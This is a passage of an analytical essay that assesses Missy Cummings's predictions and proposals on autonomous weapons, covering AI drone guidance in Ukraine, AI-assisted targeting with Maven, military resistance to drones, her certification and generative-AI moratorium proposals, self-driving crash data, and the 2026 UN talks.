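The most common use in Ukraine is terminal guidance. A pilot picks a target, and if jamming cuts the connection, the drone continues towards it on its own. A March 2025 CSIS report, which Steckler cites, found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, though the strikes remained imprecise. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells guidance modules for $300 each. Terminal guidance is a large military gain, but in picking the target, the pilot has already made the judgement that concerned Cummings.

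Other software recommends targets for people to approve. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day, and used Maven to speed up the work. An official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and drone images, said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude raised the number to 5,000 a day.

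At 5,000 targets a day, a single reviewer working around the clock would have about 17 seconds for each. Many people share the work, so this does not measure how long anyone looked, but the volume of targets is a reason approval might become a formality. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that a human's approval may not amount to control. A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 175 children and teachers, and the US military opened a formal investigation. Steckler does not attribute the strike to an error by AI. Cummings's prediction did not cover this use of software. She asked when a machine could replace human judgement, whereas Maven leaves people to make the judgements and gives them far more to make.

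There is much less evidence that weapons have chosen their own targets in combat. Older systems such as the Patriot and the Harpy can do so, but they target incoming missiles or radar signals, which are far less ambiguous than a person in a street. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that they had selected or killed anyone in that mode. Ukrainian start-ups have fielded software that recognises and classifies targets, yet according to Steckler every unmanned system there still needs at least one pilot. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which also suggests that its drones still depend on them.

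Steckler also explains why the remaining step is hard. Software on a drone can detect familiar kinds of military equipment reasonably well, but it has more trouble telling a working vehicle from a destroyed one, or a combatant from a civilian. The best object detectors that fit on small devices perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions, and models that can reason about a scene take too long. Some of the studies date from 2023 to 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. But the most capable models run in data centres, and a drone that has lost its radio link cannot use them. Steckler expects capable autonomy soon on larger aircraft, which can carry better computers.

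The prediction has held for nearly ten years in the case Cummings described, a drone that identifies a particular person and judges the risk to bystanders. But it was hard to get wrong, because "several years" is not a specific deadline.

### Military spending on autonomy

Cummings thought commercial success might make autonomous systems familiar enough for governments to fund them at levels closer to their spending on crewed aircraft. In 2023 the Biden administration launched the Replicator Initiative, the first big American attempt to mass-produce such systems, and promised several thousand cheap ones within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline, the initiative had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had performed poorly against jamming on the battlefield in Ukraine.

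Replicator had no budget line of its own, so Pentagon leaders took the money from the armed services' existing budgets, hoping to avoid new bureaucracy. The services then insisted on using their own contracting arrangements, and a committee of their officers picked the aircraft. Two officials who worked on the programme told Steckler that these procedures were a major cause of the poor result. Weak American manufacturing also contributed.

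Far more money is available now. US defence appropriations reached a record of about $1 trillion in 2026, and President Trump has requested $1.5 trillion for 2027, though Congress will decide the final amount. These totals cover all kinds of defence spending, including salaries and submarines, and do not show how much goes to autonomy. The $1 billion or more for Drone Dominance is a better sign of interest, but it is only about a tenth of one per cent of the 2026 total, and the winning drone was not autonomous. The change is clearer in private investment. Venture capital for defence technology grew from $7 billion a year a decade ago to nearly $50 billion in 2025, which makes Cummings's description of a sector very short of research money seem out of date.

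The cause also seems to differ from the one she proposed. Steckler attributes the new political will to the war in Ukraine and competition with China. Driverless taxis may have made some officials more comfortable with autonomy, but officers could see for themselves that cheap drones were destroying tanks.

### Resistance inside the armed forces

Cummings blamed the slow adoption of drones partly on officers who accepted them only in supporting roles. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, tested a broader version of this idea by sorting the obstacles to autonomous drones into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight of missions.

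The section on culture strongly supports Cummings. In Iraq in 2006 an Army task force paired Apache attack helicopters with drones, and its commander said mission success rose from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. From 2014 the Army tried the pairing again with the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone, and treated it as a way for helicopter pilots to see more. In 2016, a year before Cummings's paper, the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre argued against buying many more drones: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." Her paper attributes almost exactly this attitude to the Air Force and Navy.

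But the same case complicates her explanation. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that Apaches could handle, so crews had good practical reasons to leave it behind. The Army still kept the programme going until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, because its officers earned promotion by persisting and reporting success. An institution hostile to drones would have dropped it sooner. Steckler concludes that the military resists new methods but, once it has adopted one, keeps it even when it fails.

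Resistance also comes from outside the services. For more than a decade the Air Force has wanted to retire its Global Hawk drone and spend the money on a drone that can better withstand jamming, but congressional committees have repeatedly blocked it. Even Ukraine's commanders at first dismissed first-person-view drones as too crude, and accepted them only when they would otherwise have lost territory. Steckler relies on interviews, case histories and personal experience, and does not measure how much delay each obstacle causes. The study shows that Cummings identified a real obstacle, but not that it mattered more than batteries, factories or Congress.

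On testing, the study supports Cummings's most practical warning, that armed forces would field systems without adequate safeguards. Steckler blames the Switchblade's poor performance in Ukraine on initial tests that had not prepared it for such heavy jamming. In May 2025 the Pentagon nevertheless ordered cuts of nearly 74 per cent to the staff and 80 per cent to the budget of its weapons-testing office. Cummings had expected poor testing to result from defence companies lacking money and expertise, but the government chose to test less in a year when those companies were attracting more private money than ever.

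## From opposing a ban to certification and a moratorium, 2019 to 2026

In 2017 Cummings doubted that a ban on autonomous weapons would work, but she did not set out an alternative until December 2019, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay for the engineers' magazine *Technology and Society*. She wrote that the international community should demand "meaningful human certification" instead of "meaningful human control".

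### Meaningful human certification

Cummings complained that "meaningful human control" could mean almost anything. It might mean that a person launches the weapon, possibly from 4,000 miles away, or that a person watches it until impact and can call it off, which requires judging correctly under stress, with incomplete information and very little time. She used two accidents to show how little such control can achieve.

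In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided weapon, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the error got through the review process.

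In April 1994 two American F-15 fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq. Their pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on the radar aircraft overseeing the zone had given the helicopters permission to enter, but the controller talking to the fighters did not know this. One government investigation found that 130 human errors helped cause the accident.

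The embassy bombing involved a static target and should have been a case of low uncertainty. Cummings concluded from it that human control matters most when people choose the target, because the pilot's main job after that is to carry the weapon to the right point in the sky. In her view, a Tomahawk cruise missile does this better. It can fly more than 1,000 miles, find its way by matching the ground to stored images, and strike within metres. The helicopters were dynamic targets, and she concluded from that case that people under time pressure often misjudge what they see, although the image-recognition software of 2019 would have done worse.

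Cummings therefore proposes certifying both the target and the weapon. Senior officials certify that the target is lawful and the attack proportionate, and set out the conditions under which this remains true. Manufacturers and armed forces certify the weapon, and must prove by rigorous testing that it can resist hacking and is significantly better than a person in similar circumstances at identifying the target, reacting to events and following the rules of engagement. Cummings thought the Tomahawk met this standard for well-mapped static targets. No weapon that relied on machine learning met it for dynamic targets, and she did not expect any to do so soon.

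If an autonomous weapon ever killed fewer people by mistake than human operators did, Cummings argued, commanders would be obliged to use it. She imagined a weapon that detects a child in the last seconds of an attack and diverts itself, which no remote operator could do in time. She also wanted to end the American policy of indemnifying weapons manufacturers against battlefield accidents, writing, "It is this policy that should be banned."

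### The case for human control

The two accidents show that people make terrible mistakes, but not how often. Calling a weapon "better than human" requires a measured human error rate, which Cummings did not give here or in 2017. A certified weapon also might not have spared the helicopters. If its data had not included the friendly aircraft in the area, it would have started with the same false information as the pilots. Belgrade is a problem for her argument too, because the people who approved the target made the mistake, and her proposal would still have people approve targets. Cummings acknowledged this and replied that at least the line of accountability was clear.

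Testing is the greatest difficulty. Cummings conceded that engineers did not know how to predict when an image-recognition program would misidentify something, especially in unforeseen conditions. Even in foreseen conditions, a weapon that must misidentify fewer than one target in 1,000 would have to complete about 3,000 independent trials without an error before testers could be 95 per cent confident that it met the standard. That confidence would extend only to conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy has good reason to create different ones. People also fail in unfamiliar situations, but they can sometimes recognise that something is strange and hold their fire.

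Other objections do not depend on test results. Greater accuracy does not answer Roff and Moyes's premise that most people reject force applied without human control. The supposed obligation to use the better weapon is also based on mistakes per attack and leaves out the number of attacks. If a certified weapon halves the error rate but makes attacking so easy that a government attacks three times as often, mistaken deaths rise by half. Cummings raised a version of this risk when she warned that such weapons might make governments less inclined towards diplomacy. She gave this as a reason to take the approval of targets as seriously as the testing of weapons.

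Cummings's disagreement with supporters of human control is narrower than it appears in the essay. Horowitz and Scharre had already made design and testing part of meaningful human control, and Cummings kept people in charge of choosing targets. The two sides differ mainly over dynamic targets. Under certification, people could approve these targets in advance and a machine could identify them later. Ending indemnity would partly close the accountability gap, provided victims could bring a claim.

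### The 2025 moratorium on generative AI

Six years later, Cummings called for a temporary ban on controlling weapons with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content from patterns learned in training data. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, she argued that nobody should use generative AI to control, direct, guide or govern a weapon, whether on board or remotely. The moratorium would last until developers could reliably predict hallucinations (outputs that the system has made up) and had access to real-world test facilities. One of her concerns was a partnership with OpenAI to detect and respond to aerial threats, which the defence company Anduril announced in December 2024.

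The paper reuses the SRKE framework to assess where generative AI belongs. Cummings wrote that conventional automation and older kinds of machine learning had made drones reliable at tasks based on skills and rules, but that none of these technologies could handle tasks requiring knowledge or expertise. In 2023 a Russian jet dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for protecting itself, and delays in the radio link kept its human supervisors from stepping in.

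Cummings illustrated expertise with an Iraqi factory that the United States bombed in 1991. A sign in English labelled it a baby milk factory, but the US government said that it made biological weapons, and people still dispute which was true. Whoever decided whether to bomb it had to consider what the plant had produced before, whether Iraq could have converted it, and whether the sign was a trick. Cummings thought that companies putting generative AI into weapons mistook its fluent answers for this kind of reasoning. She argued that hallucinations would only add to the uncertainty.

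Cummings did not think human supervision would solve the problem. Operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure become overloaded and may then accept whatever the system recommends, a tendency called automation bias. The same distrust of last-minute human control led her to favor certification in 2019.

Cummings also compared how long the military had developed each technology. Drones had 30 years of military development before they were first deployed in 1995, driverless cars had four, and generative AI had none. She inferred that nobody had tested generative AI thoroughly enough to know how it fails. She dated generative AI from a 2014 paper on a method of generating images. That choice is somewhat arbitrary, because today's language models use a different design, but her point about military testing does not depend on the date.

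A weaker part of the argument is a chart that ranks uses of AI by potential harm and non-determinism, with generative AI in weapons ranked highest on both. Cummings wrote that neural networks give a different output every time, even for the same input. This claim has the same problem as her 2017 definition of autonomy. A language model can still make unexpected mistakes after developers remove most of its randomness, so the case for a moratorium is really about errors that people cannot predict.

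### GPT-4 and the models of late 2026

Most of her evidence about reasoning came from tests of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Without significant human help, it produced a successful plan in roughly 12 per cent of attempts. In another study it found the right route on a grid 10.3 per cent of the time, and 14.7 per cent when researchers had it visualise the grid. Cummings chose GPT-4 because it was the latest model with many published papers about its reasoning, not counting preprints. That standard is respectable, but it meant relying on a model more than two years old in a fast-moving field.

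Newer models have made her claims about mathematics and reasoning out of date. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Models have also improved quickly on unfamiliar problems. When the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best models scored under 1 per cent, although people could solve all of its environments. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. These results do not prove that such a model could guide a weapon, since the tests do not involve a drone's noisy sensors or an enemy trying to deceive it.

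Her claims about hallucination have lasted better. She cited estimates of 28.6 per cent for GPT-4 in scientific writing and 58 per cent in legal analysis, and OpenAI's own range of 33 to 79 per cent for its latest models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counts only the questions a model cannot answer correctly, and measures how often it guesses at them instead of admitting that it does not know. In October and November 2026 it reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 11 and 4 per cent for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. A model that gets 80 questions in 100 right and guesses at 59 per cent of the rest therefore gives about 12 false answers.

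The wide range suggests that developers can greatly reduce guessing. But Cummings's condition for lifting the moratorium was that they could predict when a hallucination would occur, and an officer cannot tell from a low average whether a particular answer is false. A test of factual knowledge is also weak evidence of how well a model would identify a truck.

### What the crash data can show

Armed forces rarely publish the failures of their AI, so Cummings turned to driverless cars for evidence. Her results appear in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems* (2026), which the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss-backed foundation, published in February. She sorted crashes in California in 2023 into four groups:

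| Type of crash | Share |
|---|---|
| Possible false detections, in which the car brakes for something that is not there and the vehicle behind hits it | 50% |
| Unexpected actions by others | 33% |
| Missed detections | 10% |
| Planning mistakes | 7% |

In one of the crashes, in San Francisco, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car run by Cruise, which General Motors had bought. The Cruise car braked, hit her, and then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet as it moved to the kerb. Cummings wrote that developers had anticipated missed detections and planning mistakes, but discovered the other two types only after cars were on real roads. If that is right, five-sixths of the crashes were of kinds that simulation had not revealed, which is her best argument for testing AI weapons on physical ranges.

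The share of crashes that are rear-end collisions does not measure how dangerous driverless cars are, because it leaves out how far they drove. Cummings was concerned that half of driverless cars' crashes were rear-end collisions, compared with about 30 per cent for human drivers. Suppose human drivers have ten crashes per million miles, three of them from behind, and driverless cars have four, two of them from behind. The driverless share is higher (50 per cent against 30), but driverless cars are hit from behind less often per mile.

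The 50 per cent figure is also uncertain. In her 2025 paper Cummings put missed detections at about 10 per cent of crashes and wrote that false detections had caused twice as many, which would be about 20 per cent. The 50 and 20 per cent figures may cover different sets of crashes, but she did not explain the difference. She also called the false detections "possible", since a car may brake hard for a good reason and still be hit.

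Published crash rates for Waymo are much more favourable. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024) used insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. The insurance study probably misses many rear-end collisions caused by false detections, because insurers usually hold the driver behind liable. Waymo staff worked on both studies, and neither covers Cruise.

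Cummings dismissed any claim that AI drives better than people, because remote staff help all of these cars. She was right that the rates measure the cars and the staff together. But the rates are good evidence that the combination is safer than an ordinary driver, and she cannot refute that with her percentages. The rates are much weaker evidence about weapons, which, as she pointed out, move too fast for anyone to supervise in the same way.

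### Whether the positions are consistent

In the same paper, Cummings preferred "rigorous governance and testing protocols" to outright bans. She called banning AI in weapons impractical because the same AI can run a smart home device or plan an airliner's route. She had also made this dual-use objection in 2017, and she repeated it only months after proposing to prohibit one kind of AI in weapons. She cited the 2025 paper but did not discuss how its moratorium fitted with her new advice.

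The two positions can be reconciled because the moratorium is temporary, covers one technology, and ends when developers meet testing requirements. Cummings acknowledged in 2025 that generative AI cannot mature without exposure to the real world, and proposed publicly supported test ranges to provide it. A government could test generative AI on such a range while keeping it out of combat.

Her reason for calling a ban impractical is harder to reconcile with the moratorium. Language models have even more civilian uses than the navigation software she discussed in 2017, so if civilian use made a ban impractical, it would make the moratorium impractical too. The moratorium avoids this problem by restricting a use of the technology rather than the technology itself, but a ban on autonomous weapons could do the same. Inspectors would have as much trouble enforcing the moratorium as the ban.

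The moratorium's scope is also unclear. Cummings concluded that generative AI has no place in "the control or targeting of any weapon" and was not ready even as an assistive tool. Read literally, that conclusion would prohibit the US military's use of Claude in Maven. Cummings disclosed that, when the conference accepted her paper, she was advising a privacy and civil liberties committee at Palantir, which supplies Maven. Her conclusion would have restricted Palantir's business, so her advisory role does not obviously explain it.

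### American rules and testing

Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on meaningful human control, and Lauren Kahn put such tools in a separate category. Both have worked on policy at the Pentagon. In October 2026 they wrote *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. They distinguish between deciding to start an operation, choosing targets, and using a particular weapon. In their view, software that recommends targets to commanders belongs to the second stage and is not a weapon system, so a rule about autonomous weapons would not cover it, even if people approved its suggestions too quickly.

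Horowitz and Kahn also argue that autonomy is a matter of degree, depending on how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets. They blame the lack of shared terms for part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. They come close to Cummings on language models, writing that it is not yet clear what such models would add to an autonomous weapon and that including one would greatly increase the testing required. If they are right, armed forces would lose little from a moratorium at present, though Horowitz and Kahn do not propose one.

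The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is still the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Cummings wrote in 2025 that the Pentagon insists on a human in the loop when a weapon contains AI, but the directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Congress may go further, as the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill contains dozens of pages of detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. Horowitz and Kahn think these rules come from the same confusion about terms.

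The directive already calls for realistic testing, so it overlaps with certification. But certification needs testers, and in 2025 the Pentagon ordered deep cuts to its weapons-testing office. In 2026 Cummings complained that the government had significantly reduced its workforce for testing AI, and she asked the UN, NATO and interested countries to develop detailed testing protocols themselves.

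### The UN talks

The UN talks have concentrated on a definition and a possible treaty. On 4 September 2026 the expert group on autonomous weapons agreed to describe them as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Cummings had asked in 2017 whether "weapon" meant the missile or the drone carrying it, and under this description the two together can count as the weapon.

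The wording raises a similar question about everything else connected to the weapon. As Aurel Sari explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), an earlier draft included only components that were "functionally integrated". That would have excluded, for instance, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery which can fire without it. The agreed text is looser, and in a network of sensors and computers it may be impossible to say in advance which parts belong to the weapon. Some might then need the legal review that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. In an August working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) was more positive about the description in the draft report, calling it "workable and principled" and urging governments not to narrow it.

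The resemblance to Cummings's question is not evidence that she influenced the text. Sari traces the changes in wording to drafts by the group's chair and to the need for terms that different delegations would accept. A citation of her 2017 paper in an official report would show that the report's writers had used it, but not that it had changed a government's decision. Even Cummings's papers of 2025 and 2026 cite her 2019 essay and not the Chatham House paper.

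Support for a treaty was broad before the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in November. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a draft protocol in 2027, and a Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's committees suggested finishing the talks by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. Just before the conference, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the US and Russia looked set to resist negotiations on binding rules.

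They succeeded in the early hours of 21 November, when Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and objected to a mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press also reported a softened outcome. Governments agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment that it will be binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed a clear mandate to negotiate.

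Cummings had predicted that a ban would be hard to achieve because civilian and military technology overlap. That overlap complicated the definition, but governments agreed on one in September. The treaty stalled in November because two major military powers did not want to be bound. Their opposition would also hinder certification, which, as Cummings proposed it in 2019, depends on international standards that nobody has yet written.
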